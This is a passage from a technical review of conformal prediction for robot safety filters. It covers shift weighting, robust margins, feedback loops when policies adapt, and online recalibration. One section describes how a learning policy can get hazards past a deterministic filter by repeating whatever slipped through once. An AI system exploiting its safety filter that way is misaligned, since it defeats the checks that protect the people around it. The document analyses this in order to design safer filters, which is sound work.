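The most direct remedy is to collect new calibration cases after the change. Barber and colleagues give older cases less weight, for example by giving each case 99% of the weight of the next newer one. If k independent cases have arrived since the change, coverage falls by at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. In a simulation with two abrupt changes and a 90% target, such weights raised average coverage from 83.5% to 88.4%. But every new case needs a known outcome, and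 collecting 300 new hazards on a real robot would probably be too risky.

### Weighting cases by how common they have become

Under covariate shift, the old outcomes are still valid and only their mix is wrong. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the mix with a weight for each case:

w(x) = probability of x after the change / probability of x in the calibration data

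Here x is the information available to the filter before the outcome, such as the state and the proposed action. For continuous quantities, the weight is a ratio of probability densities.

The rank argument needs only a small change. Suppose someone mixes the new case with the n calibration cases and forgets which one is new. Without a shift, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, a case with a weight of 6 is six times as likely to be the new one as a case with a weight of 1. Each calibration case therefore gets the share

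pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new))

and the new case gets the remaining share. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of the calibration cases up to that score add up to at least 1 − α. If the new case's own share exceeds α, the others can never reach that sum and the threshold is infinite.

With the correct weights, coverage is again at least 1 − α. The weights can all be off by the same factor, because this doesn't change each weight's share of the total. This helps when a filter is calibrated on hazards. If the dynamics and the backup policy stay the same, the weights for states and actions also correct the mix of hazards, so engineers don't need any hazards from the new policy.

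Correcting for the shift requires knowing the weights. One way to estimate them is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration cases from deployment cases. If it gives a case a probability p of coming from deployment, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five variables. They resampled the test data to create a shift, which reduced the coverage of 90% intervals to 82.2%. The true weights restored coverage to 90.8%, and the estimated weights restored it to 91.0%.

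### The weight for a new policy

When the task policy changes but the dynamics don't, the weight is a product of two ratios, as Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, show:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] · [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

The occupancy d(s) is the share of time the machine spends in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in that state. Engineers can compute the action ratio directly if both policies output probabilities. The occupancy ratio is harder to compute because it depends on where earlier actions have taken the machine. If both policies start from the same mix of states, it equals 1 only for the first action after the switch.

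Related methods predict a new policy's total reward from recordings of an old one. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) estimates a state ratio and the old policy's action probabilities separately. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) identifies better estimates of the combined ratio as the most significant direction for further research.

Suppose the car's old policy spent 20% of its steps near the obstacle and steered hard in a quarter of those steps. The new policy spends 40% of its steps there and steers hard in three quarters of those. The engineers have 100 calibration cases from the old policy.

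| Situation | Old policy | New policy | Occupancy ratio × action ratio | Calibration cases | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 80% | 60% | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 80 | under 2 cm |
| Near obstacle, gentle steering | 15% | 10% | 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 | 15 | under 2 cm |
| Near obstacle, hard steering | 5% | 30% | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 cm |

Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target sets its margin at the 91st smallest error, which is under 2 centimetres. Under the new policy, this margin fails in all the hard turns, so coverage is below 70%.

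After weighting, the 95 small errors have a total weight of 70 and the five large ones have a total of 30. A new hard turn adds its own weight of 6, which brings the total to 106. The small errors make up 66% of this and each large one adds 5.7%, so the sum passes 90% only at the largest error, and the margin is therefore 7 centimetres. For a new case on the open floor, the margin is 6 centimetres. If the target were 95%, the hard turn's own share of 5.7% would exceed the permitted 5%, and its margin would be infinite.

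A common measure of how much information remains after weighting is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it is 10,000/232, or about 43. Even that is flattering, since the margin depends on just five hard turns.

### Restoring coverage on robot recordings

Mittal and Gupta tested the weights on a published version of DINO-WM, the type of world model that Khan and Šiljak studied. They used 192 single-step transitions from 15 recordings of a real robot arm that picked, pushed and folded objects. The score was the error in the predicted image features.

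To create a shift, they ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved, then sampled small movements more often for calibration and large ones more often for testing. The model's errors were usually larger on large movements. At the strongest setting, the transition with the largest movement was 20 times as likely to be drawn for testing as for calibration. Each repetition used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws, and the table gives averages over 50 repetitions with a 90% coverage target. The clipped version replaced every weight above 5 with 5.

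| Total variation distance | Coverage, no weights | Coverage, learned weights | Coverage, clipped weights | Effective sample size, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Without weights, coverage at the strongest shift was far below the target but well above the 26% that the total variation bound guarantees. The learned weights restored coverage by raising the average threshold from 0.94 to 1.28. If a filter's safety distance is proportional to this threshold, that distance would increase by about a third.

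Estimated weights are exactly right for a distribution slightly different from the intended one. Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage falls below the target by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. For the learned weights at the strongest shift, this distance was 0.9%, which guarantees at least 89.1% coverage. Clipping the weights raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but raised the distance to 18.7%. The clipped weights looked more stable because they had calibrated the model for a milder shift than the one it faced.

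A small effective sample size makes coverage vary more between calibration sets, though it doesn't lower the average. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, the standard deviation of coverage across repetitions was about 5 percentage points at the strongest shift, compared with about 1.5 without a shift. Engineers with a single calibration set could easily end up with 85% coverage. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) prove an upper bound on the coverage error that includes a term proportional to 1/√ESS. This explains why concentrated weights are risky, but for an effective sample size of 73 and 90% confidence, that term alone is 71 percentage points, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

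These results confirm that weighting works when its assumptions hold, and the experiment was designed to satisfy them. No robot ran a new policy. The calibration and test draws came from the same 192 transitions, so every test case had some chance of appearing in the calibration set, with the same outcome in both. The classifier also had the correct form and received the one number that Mittal and Gupta used to create the shift. Engineers with a real new policy would have to find out which features of the images and actions had changed.

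The test looked only at single steps, so it doesn't show how well the weights would work for whole trajectories, where a new policy gradually changes which states the machine visits. It also measured coverage of errors in image features rather than missed hazards.

### States that the calibration data lack

If the new policy drives into the rectangle that the car never entered before, the weight is infinite because its denominator, the old probability, is zero. Reweighting can't correct for this because there are no calibration cases from the rectangle to reweight. If a new policy spends 20% of its steps in such places, its overall coverage could be as low as 72%, even with perfect weights and 90% coverage everywhere else.

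With exact weights, the threshold in the rectangle would be infinite, so a cautious filter would refuse the action and the problem would at least be visible. Estimated weights can hide it. In the test with wing sections, one type of classifier sometimes gave a 100% probability that a case was new, which made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore capped its probabilities at 99%, which reduces an infinite weight to 99. The cap is harmless if the classifier is merely overconfident, but in the rectangle it would replace a correct infinite threshold with one that looks ordinary.

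The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Nakamura and colleagues' latent has 544, so a classifier may be able to tell almost every deployment case from every calibration case, perhaps by details unrelated to the model's errors. A few calibration cases would then carry nearly all the weight.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues instead drop the new cases that have too little support in the calibration data and calibrate only for the rest. On benchmarks that predict properties of molecules, this reduced the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. The guarantee applies only to the cases they keep. Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) notes that weights favouring the region where two groups overlap give a valid guarantee, but for a different population.

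A safety filter can't skip an unfamiliar situation, because the car is already in it. The filter can reject the proposed action, but the backup policy may be no more reliable there. Tabbara and colleagues suspect this is true of one of their highway filters.

### The same action with a different result

Weights also fail when the dynamics change. On the slippery floor, the car moves 2.5 centimetres further per step than before. If the policy still visits the same states, every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. If the old errors never exceeded 1 centimetre and the engineers use that as the margin, every new error is at least 1.5 centimetres, so coverage falls from 100% to zero.

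A classifier that receives several recent images might detect that the floor has become slippery. It would then give more weight to old cases that resemble the slippery floor. But those cases were recorded on the old floor, so the correction would still use the wrong errors. The classifier would be more useful for warning that the floor has changed.

### A threshold for every distribution within a given distance

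Engineers choose a distance r, and robust conformal prediction sets a threshold that maintains the target coverage for every distribution of scores within that distance of the calibration data. They don't need to know which cases have become more common.

When the shift is measured by total variation, correcting for it means reserving part of the permitted error rate. With 99 hazards and a 5% limit on misses, the ordinary threshold is the fifth smallest score. If the distribution of scores may shift by 3 percentage points, only 2 points remain and the threshold becomes the second smallest score. If it may shift by 5 points, nothing remains and the filter must refuse everything.

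The robust method works only if the distance is smaller than the permitted error rate. In Mittal and Gupta's test with a distance of 46.4%, coverage without weights fell by 21 points. The scores had therefore shifted by at least 21 points, which is more than the 10% error that 90% intervals permit, so no finite threshold from the robust method could have protected them. Weighting succeeded because it used information about which cases had become more common, while the robust method's threshold has to hold for the worst shift of a given size.

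*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows a share ρ of the scores to change by any amount and the rest to move by at most ε. Apart from a correction for sample size, the method raises the coverage level by ρ and then adds ε to the threshold. Adding ε suits the slippery floor, where each one-step error grows by at most 2.5 centimetres. Setting ε to 2.5 centimetres would restore coverage there, although the old and new errors would count as completely different under total variation. For a ten-step plan, ε would have to be 25 centimetres.

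This approach suits safety filters well. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that surrounds a predicted path with an enlarged error region and overrides the controller if any path inside that region would break a safety rule.

### Generating calibration data for the current environment

A margin that covers every plausible environment can be so wide that the machine hardly moves. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) reduce the margin needed for a self-driving car by first adapting the calibration data to the current environment. They assume the car can observe a quantity that describes its surroundings, such as traffic density. A diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into realistic data, then produces artificial prediction errors for the observed value. Robust conformal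 prediction adds a margin for the difference between these artificial errors and real ones, and a planner keeps the car outside the resulting regions.

In the simulated test, a car shared a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. Ten environments changed the agents' destinations by increasing amounts. The car measured how fast the agents moved sideways and used this to choose the artificial errors. The diffusion model trained on five environments and had never seen the other five. Rahaman and colleagues compared four ways of setting the regions, with a target of 90%:

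- Calibration data from one fixed environment led to frequent safety violations when the car planned its whole route at the start.
- Artificial errors for the current environment, without an extra margin, also led to some violations.
- A margin estimated from test data kept the car almost perfectly safe and met the coverage target in all ten environments.
- A margin computed from the diffusion model's training error did equally well.

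Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions even where coverage was poor, so a car that rarely crashes may still have badly calibrated prediction regions.

The last method's guarantee has a gap. Its formula limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on the average squared movement between the two sets of scores, but the margin is based on no score moving by more than the limit. If 1% of the scores moved by ten times the limit and the rest stayed put, the distance would still be within it. The good results are evidence for the method in this corridor, but the theorem doesn't fully cover them.

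Computing time is another constraint. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and with 500 to 1,000 artificial errors the total stayed under half a second. The simulated car acts every 125 milliseconds, so a planner that took close to half a second would be several steps late, although Rahaman and colleagues consider these times fast enough for real-time use.

### Where would the distance come from?

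Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions without prior knowledge. Engineers can treat it as a tuning parameter, as they often do with safety margins. This may work well, but the stated 90% coverage is then only as reliable as their guess. SafeOpt has a similar problem because its guarantee depends on a norm bound that engineers can't derive from ordinary knowledge.

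Engineers could also use a few runs in the new environment to estimate its distance from the calibration data. But nine comparable runs with known outcomes are enough for ordinary conformal prediction at a 90% level, which doesn't require a distance. Estimating a distance makes more sense if the engineers can reuse it, for example by measuring it in several cities and assuming that the next city differs no more than those did. Rahaman and colleagues do something similar for a new environment by pooling data from the most similar known ones. This is reasonable if conditions vary smoothly, but comparing environments by traffic density won't detect ice on the road.

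Data without outcomes are easier to collect, since the car can record what it sees and does before anyone knows whether its predictions were right. Even with such data, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating total variation as impractical without knowing the probability densities, and proposes other ways to limit the loss of coverage. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) estimates the mismatch from a summary of the inputs, assuming that this summary reflects any change in the scores. It proves that without some such assumption, a prediction set that is valid in the worst case must include nearly everything. The assumption is plausible when a new policy visits different places, but it fails if the floor becomes slippery and looks the same.

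The distance may also depend on the margin. Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work the case where other road users react to the car. In that case, widening the margin would change how the car drives and how others respond, so a distance measured beforehand might no longer apply.

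## Does calibration survive a policy that adapts to the filter?

A conformal threshold generally loses its guarantee once the policy under the filter adapts to it. The threshold is calibrated on errors or hazards from one pattern of behaviour, and that pattern changes when engineers install the threshold or retrain the policy. In one simulation, recalibrating after every change without allowing for the next change left coverage near zero for several rounds, against a target of 90%. Several proposed repairs restore a guarantee, but each adds an assumption, such as a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to a car. Engineers can check assumptions about their own policy fairly easily, but assumptions about how people and other machines react are much harder to check.

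### A threshold that changes its own data

Suppose a car has to pass a pedestrian, and its filter keeps it outside a circle around the pedestrian's predicted position. Engineers first use a radius of 200 centimetres. At that distance the pedestrian hardly reacts, and 95% of the prediction errors are below 40 centimetres, so the engineers reduce the radius to 40. The car now passes much closer, the pedestrian steps aside, and the 95th percentile of the errors rises to 80 centimetres. The new radius is far too small because it was calibrated on drives in which the pedestrian hardly reacted.

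The engineers can recalibrate, but each new radius changes the behaviour again. If every extra centimetre of radius lowers the 95% mark by a quarter of a centimetre, the radius goes from 40 cm to 80 cm, then 70 cm, then 72.5 cm, and settles at 72 cm. If every extra centimetre instead lowers the mark by a full centimetre, the radius alternates between 40 cm and 200 cm forever.

The same loop can occur when nobody reacts to the car. A world model is often less accurate close to a wall because few recordings come from there. A smaller margin around the wall therefore leads the car into states where the model's errors are larger. Retraining the task policy adds another loop, because a policy trained with the filter on learns which actions the filter allows. If the engineers then recalibrate on the new policy's behaviour, they give it a new threshold to adapt to.

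### What a cruise control filter assumes

In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) state the problem as a formal condition for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance behind the car in front. A threshold calibrated on whole drives is valid only for the filter that was running during those drives. Engineers who use the threshold to change the filter need fresh calibration data or a separate bound on the resulting shift.

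The filter predicts the next state from a finished policy's proposed action, using eight models of the car that differ in mass, road slope and response to commands. It then changes the action only as much as needed for every model to predict a sufficient margin. The gap to the car in front must be at least 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Conformal calibration at a 10% level, using 500 recorded transitions, sets the extra margin for prediction errors.

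The comparison covered 12 policies and, for each filter, 2,400 simulated drives of up to 50 seconds. The second and last rows of the table use a barrier filter, which here lets the car lose at most a fifth of its remaining margin in one step, so braking starts earlier.

| Filter | Drives that kept the required gap | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 0% |
| Barrier filter, one model | 74.4% | 8.1% |
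| Fixed conformal margin | 88.9% | 6.5% |
| Conformal margin, updated while driving | 94.3% | 6.6% |
| Fixed margin about five times as large | 95.3% | 6.8% |
| Barrier filter, eight models | 99.0% | 8.0% |

The safest filter had no conformal margin, but in a separate comparison that changed nothing else, adding the margin raised the share of safe drives from 83.0% to 87.6%. None of the filtered drives ended in a collision, compared with 904 of the unfiltered ones, so the remaining failures were all due to following too closely.

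Calibration on single steps did not ensure that errors stayed within the threshold for a whole drive. In a test with 120 drives, 97% of separately recorded one-step errors were within the threshold, but no drive stayed within it throughout. The calibration transitions came from random cruising, whereas the car in front braked during every test drive. The model assumes that the car in front holds its speed, so braking at 4 metres per second squared adds an error of 0.4 metres per second in each 0.1-second step, more than four times the threshold of 0.092.

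Zhou and colleagues then calibrated on the largest error in each drive, which gave thresholds of 0.40 to 0.41, and changed the filter accordingly. Such a change calls for fresh calibration, but in their test it barely changed the number of drives that stayed within the threshold, which went from 165 of 180 to 164. The number that kept the required gap rose from 149 to 170. The filter had little effect on the largest errors because they came from the braking of the car in front, which did not react to the car behind. The policies were also frozen, so they could not learn to use the new margin.

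A formal guarantee for this filter would need four premises:

- The calibration errors are independent, and the distribution of new errors lies within a known total variation distance of theirs. This distance has to cover the shift caused by whichever threshold the data happen to produce. Zhou and colleagues assumed such a limit and never estimated it.
- A prediction error of a given size can reduce the safety margin only by a known amount. This follows from the formula for the gap.
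- The filter enforces a large enough margin for the same model that defined the errors. Logs from one version confirmed this setting for all 90,000 steps.
- Emergency braking, which takes over when the filter finds no acceptable action, also satisfies the constraint. It took over in 1,224 of those steps, and in 812 of them even full braking could not satisfy every model.

A changing filter or policy most threatens the premise about the size of the shift, which is also the only premise without any measurement.

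### A policy that chooses its hazards

A 5% miss rate applies to a single hazard drawn from the same distribution as the calibration hazards. If a policy proposes 20 independent hazards and the filter accepts each with 5% probability, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A policy that learns can get far more hazards past the filter than one that proposes them at random. Most filters are deterministic, so a hazard that passes once will pass again in the same situation. If the filter misses 5% of hazards like those in the calibration set, a policy that proposes 1,000 such hazards at random gets about 50 past it. A policy that repeats the first hazard to get through needs about 20 attempts to find it, and gets roughly 980 of its 1,000 through. The filter's miss rate on hazards like those in the calibration set is still 5%.

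The search is easier when the misses are concentrated in one kind of hazard, as they were for the filter that used the planner's latent in Mootz and colleagues' maze. A policy that proposed only hazards due to the block would raise that filter's miss rate more than eightfold, even with the filter unchanged.

A policy can learn to exploit the filter without being trained to defeat it. If it is rewarded for speed, it will try tighter corners. Because it loses time whenever the filter refuses one, training favours whatever the filter accepts, unless crashes are frequent and reduce the reward enough to outweigh the time saved. Policies can exploit learned models in the same way, which may be why the method without an uncertainty penalty did so badly in Yu and colleagues' test with the four-legged robot.

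Engineers can introduce the same bias when they choose among finished policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) connects this to the optimiser's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be overrated, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose 20 policies all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the engineers test each one 100 times. The policy that looks safest will have an observed failure rate of about 5% on average, half the true rate. A fresh test of the chosen policy would remove the bias, but on a real robot this means running the policy before anyone knows whether it is safe.

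### Assumptions about the function and about the cases

The Gaussian-process bounds behind SafeOpt hold for all inputs and all times at once, so they remain valid even when a policy chooses each query based on all earlier results. But they assume that the function is fixed and that its norm has a known upper limit.

Conformal prediction, by contrast, assumes nothing about the function, not even that it is smooth, but it requires the cases to arise in a particular way. A policy that picks its own cases violates that requirement.

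No refinement of conformal prediction can remove the conflict without further assumptions. For every state the machine can reach, some policy goes there and stays. A guarantee for every policy would therefore have to hold in every individual state, and Barber and colleagues review proofs that no useful guarantee of that kind is possible when states vary continuously. The repairs below avoid this impossibility by restricting the change. Two limit how much the errors can grow when the engineers change a plan or a margin, and two rely on knowing the probabilities with which each policy acts.

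### Leaving room for the reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, enlarge the radius around a pedestrian before the car changes its plan. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The car drives with a radius r that is known to be safe, at first a very large one.
2. Engineers record many drives, score each by the pedestrian's largest deviation from a fixed predicted path, and take the conformal quantile q.
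3. They choose the smallest new radius that is at least q + β · (change in the car's commands), where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change.
4. The car plans with the new radius, and the process starts again.

The third step is itself circular, because the new commands depend on the new radius. One solution is to try radii until the condition holds. The other assumes that the commands change by at most L per metre of radius. With κ = βL, the condition becomes r_new ≥ q + κ · |r_new − r|, and if q is below the current radius, the smallest solution is

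r_new = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In the pedestrian example, r is 200 centimetres, q is 40 and κ is 0.25. The formula gives 72 centimetres, the same radius that repeated calibration eventually settled on, but it avoids first using the dangerous radius of 40. The two values match exactly only because the pedestrian reacts as strongly as κ allows. If the pedestrian reacted less strongly, the first radius would be too large, and later rounds would reduce it.

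The guarantee holds in every round, whereas an earlier iterative method that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues discuss guarantees this only after the radius has settled. In each round, with 95% confidence over the draw of calibration data, at least 90% of drives stay within the radius. But the 95% applies to each round separately. If each round independently had the full 5% chance of a bad calibration, the chance of at least one in 20 rounds would again be 64%.

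In the main simulation, a car drove for five seconds near a pedestrian who moved away from it, and the prediction ignored this reaction. Each round used 1,000 drives. With the enlarged radius, coverage stayed at or above 90%, while the radius shrank and settled near 0.78 metres. When the engineers recalibrated every round without the allowance for the reaction, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius stopped changing. Two methods that kept using the first calibration had a radius of about 0.54 metres and coverage near zero. At that coverage the conformal guarantee had failed completely, although leaving the predicted region did not mean a collision, since the pedestrian stepped away from the car.

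A second test put one quadcopter among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and about 1 metre after five, and the quadcopter's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The test provides little evidence about whether the allowance is needed, because all the methods were safe in every run. The other quadcopters had trained among cautious neighbours and hardly changed their behaviour. The test also used κ = 0.6, which is below the limit of 1 for the safety guarantee but above the limit of one third for the theorem that the radius will converge.

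Whether the method protects a real pedestrian depends on β. The paper's proof computes β from the steepest possible response at each time step, which can make it grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For the simulated pedestrian, even if the car never comes closer than 0.8 metres, the formula gives about 190 metres of deviation for each metre per second of change in the car's commands. Yet this pedestrian's reaction adds at most 1 metre per second, so two of their paths could differ by no more than 10 metres after five seconds. With β at about 190, κ would be below 1 only if changing the radius by a metre changed the car's commands by about 5 millimetres per second or less.

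Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious, and suggest estimating β from trials with different radii. Some of those trials would use small radii that have not been shown to be safe, so engineers would have to run them in a simulator or with people who are not at risk. The person's reaction must also be smooth, because no finite β covers an abrupt one. For example, someone who crosses if the car seems slow enough, and otherwise waits, can change their path by metres in response to a tiny change in the car's speed.

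### Several robots at once

In a team of robots, changing one robot's margin can affect the errors of all the others. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) therefore updates all the margins together. Robots of the same class, such as ground vehicles or drones, share a margin.

Each round consists of a batch of missions with fixed margins. Because robots in the same mission influence one another, a mission counts as only one calibration case per class. Its score is the largest error of the worst robot in the class, or of the second worst if the engineers allow one robot to exceed its margin. From these scores each class c gets a conformal quantile q_c. The new margins must satisfy

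r_c ≥ q_c + κ_c · (distance between the new and old margins)

for every class, and the distance includes the changes in all classes. The constant κ_c limits how much the errors of class c can grow as the margins change. If no margins satisfy every condition, the team returns to its initial margins, which the theorem assumes to be safe. The robots can compute the quantiles by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer.

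In the first of three simulations, three light and three heavy-lift drones carried a load together. The margins covered the difference between the commanded and actual lifting force. Cherenson and Panagou derived κ from the drones' equations and from limits on the unknown forces, which gave 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. Simulated pairs of missions with different margins never exceeded these values. After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. The light drones' margin had fallen from 1.5 newtons to 0.16, but the heavy drones' margin had barely changed, at 1.48 newtons.

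The second simulation used 24 robots in four teams, which kept a formation while avoiding obstacles. With the full method, coverage stayed above 90% for ground robots and drones. Without the allowance for the shift, coverage fell below the target and more robots collided after the first update. When each robot calibrated on its own, coverage for drones fell below the target after the fifth round, even though this version allowed for changes in the robot's own margin. In the third simulation, teams tracked a moving target. Coverage again stayed above 90% with the full method, but not consistently without the allowance.

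These comparisons support the joint update, but Cherenson and Panagou state the values of κ for the last two simulations (9.4 and 10.3 for the formation, 1.6 and 11.6 for tracking) without deriving them. Large values slow progress. With κ = 10.3, a margin can close at most about 9% of the gap to the measured quantile in one round. If κ is above 1 and the quantile exceeds the current margin, no new margin satisfies the condition, because the required allowance grows faster than the margin. The team must then start over.

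Engineers can check κ if they have equations for the robots and firm limits on what the equations leave out, as in the simulation with the load. Paired simulations can show that a value of κ is too small, but they can't prove that it is large enough. If the robots worked among people, κ would again depend on how those people react, which is unknown.

### Data that earlier policies have shaped

Weighting the calibration cases can correct for one fixed change of policy, but a policy that learns from its own recordings depends on the cases used for calibration. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues addressed one round of this feedback in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022). According to Prinster and colleagues, *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), which Prinster co-wrote, extended the approach to many rounds.

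The extended method weights each case by the probability that it came last, given how each policy arose from the data before it. Suppose the first policy passes an obstacle closely 10% of the time and widely 90% of the time. The next policy passes closely 80% of the time if trained on a wide pass, and widely 60% of the time if trained on a close pass. The recordings contain one close and one wide pass in an unknown order. "Wide, then close" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and "close, then wide" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The close pass therefore has a 92% probability of being the later one and gets 92% of the weight. Ordinary conformal prediction would give each pass 50%.

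An exact calculation has to consider every possible order of the data, about 3.6 million orders for ten cases. It also requires knowing which policy the training would have produced for each order. Engineers know their own training procedure, so they could work this out in principle, but in practice they have to approximate the weights. They also have to assume that the environment stays the same, which no calculation can confirm in advance.

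Exact weights give valid prediction sets for a policy that is already fixed. But if engineers use those sets to select the next policy, the selection creates a new dependence on the data, and according to Prinster and colleagues the sets are no longer guaranteed to be valid.

### Keeping close to a trusted policy

Conformal policy control, the method that Prinster and colleagues propose, makes this selection part of the calibration. It starts with a trusted policy π₀ whose failure rate is acceptable and a new policy π that may be better but riskier. A limit β determines how far the machine may depart from the trusted policy. The machine chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

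min( π(a), β · π₀(a) )

A very small β reproduces the trusted policy, and a very large one reproduces the new policy.

Suppose the trusted policy passes an obstacle closely 10% of the time and the new policy does so 80% of the time. If a close pass breaks the safety rule 20% of the time and a wide pass never does, the trusted policy fails 2% of the time and the new one 16%. For β = 2/3, the formula gives the wide pass a value of 0.2 and the close pass 0.067. After normalization, the machine passes closely 25% of the time and fails 5% of the time. In practice, it can apply the limit as a random safety filter by drawing proposals from the new policy, accepting every wide pass and each close pass with probability 1/12, and drawing again after each refusal.

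The engineers don't know the 20% failure rate, so they choose β from recorded actions and their outcomes. They start with the smallest β and estimate the failure rate by weighting the records. To be cautious, they add an imaginary next case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome. Then they increase β step by step and stop before the first value whose estimate exceeds the permitted rate. They never consider larger values, so they are less likely to choose a β whose estimated failure rate is too low by luck.

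The theorem limits the expected failure rate to α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε, where α is the permitted rate and ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case changes. If α is 5% and ε is 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that the expected failure rate is at most 14.5%. Engineers can roughly estimate ε by swapping cases in their own data, but the bound depends on the true value. The theorem also requires exact weights, while the practical algorithm treats all earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

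The most demanding experiment used a small language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols. The task imitates the design of biological molecules, and its rules forbid some sequences. Without control, the share of forbidden sequences quickly rose to over 80% as the model trained on its results. This clearly shows optimisation driving a policy towards forbidden sequences, although there was no safety filter for the policy to exploit. With control, the share stayed within the chosen limit. When that limit was above 60%, the model even designed slightly better sequences than it did without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

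The method also worked when a learning algorithm chose its own training examples from three datasets, with a permitted rate of 20%. In another test, with a limit of 40%, a standard optimiser exceeded the limit at all three settings tried. Under conformal policy control, the same optimiser stayed below the limit with similar or better rewards. These results are encouraging, but a moving robot would need much lower failure rates, which require more calibration data.

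Most of the assumptions here are easier to check than a limit on human reactions. Engineers can test the trusted policy's failure rate with ordinary data, and if they built both policies, they can compute how likely each is to take a given action. But the method also assumes that the distribution of situations the policy faces stays the same. That is plausible when a model receives unrelated questions, but a car's next situation depends on its last action, so a new policy also changes the situations it faces.

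Treating a whole drive as one action would avoid this problem, but the probability ratio between the two policies would then be the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the trusted one to choose each of 100 actions, it is almost 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole drive. Any moderate limit on this ratio would rule out nearly all such drives, and a limit high enough to allow them would give almost all the weight to a few calibration drives.

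## Can a filter recalibrate itself while it runs?

A filter can recalibrate itself while it runs if it soon gets feedback on whether each prediction was right and the machine survives the mistakes. The standard method, adaptive conformal inference, widens the filter's margin after each mistake and narrows it slightly after each accurate prediction. Over a long run, this keeps the share of mistakes near a chosen target even if the floor, the policy and the filter all change. But the guarantee covers only the average, so mistakes can cluster, and the margin doesn't widen until after the first mistake. Such filters have reduced unsafe steps in simulation and failures on a real robot arm, though their guarantees don't cover accidents.

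### A margin that responds to mistakes

Split conformal prediction sets a margin once, from held-out cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep adjusting it. Call it an overrun when a prediction error exceeds the margin. The margin at step t is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the prediction errors so far, and after each outcome the method updates αₜ:

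αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ · (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target share of overruns, λ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 after an overrun and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a λ of 0.05, an overrun lowers αₜ by 0.045 and an accurate prediction raises it by 0.005, so the two balance if one step in ten is an overrun. If αₜ starts at 0.1, the margin covers 90% of past errors. It covers 94.5% after one overrun and 99% after two. A third makes αₜ negative and the margin infinite, so a fourth overrun in a row is impossible.

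Because αₜ always stays between −λ and 1 + λ, adding up the updates gives a bound that needs no assumptions about the data:

| share of overruns − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ)

For a target and starting value of 0.1 and a λ of 0.05, the share of overruns is at most 29% over T = 100 steps and 11.9% over 1,000. This formula limits both too many overruns and too few. The same proof gives a tighter limit on too many, the dangerous case, because αₜ can't fall below −λ. There can be at most α₁/λ + 1 overruns more than the target allows, which is three in this example, so the share is at most 13% over 100 steps and 10.3% over 1,000.

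Neither limit restricts when the overruns occur. After 179 accurate predictions in a row, αₜ is 0.995, and up to 23 overruns can follow before the margin becomes infinite. In the running example, 23 steps take 1.15 seconds, but the car has only about half a second between the last turning point and the crash.

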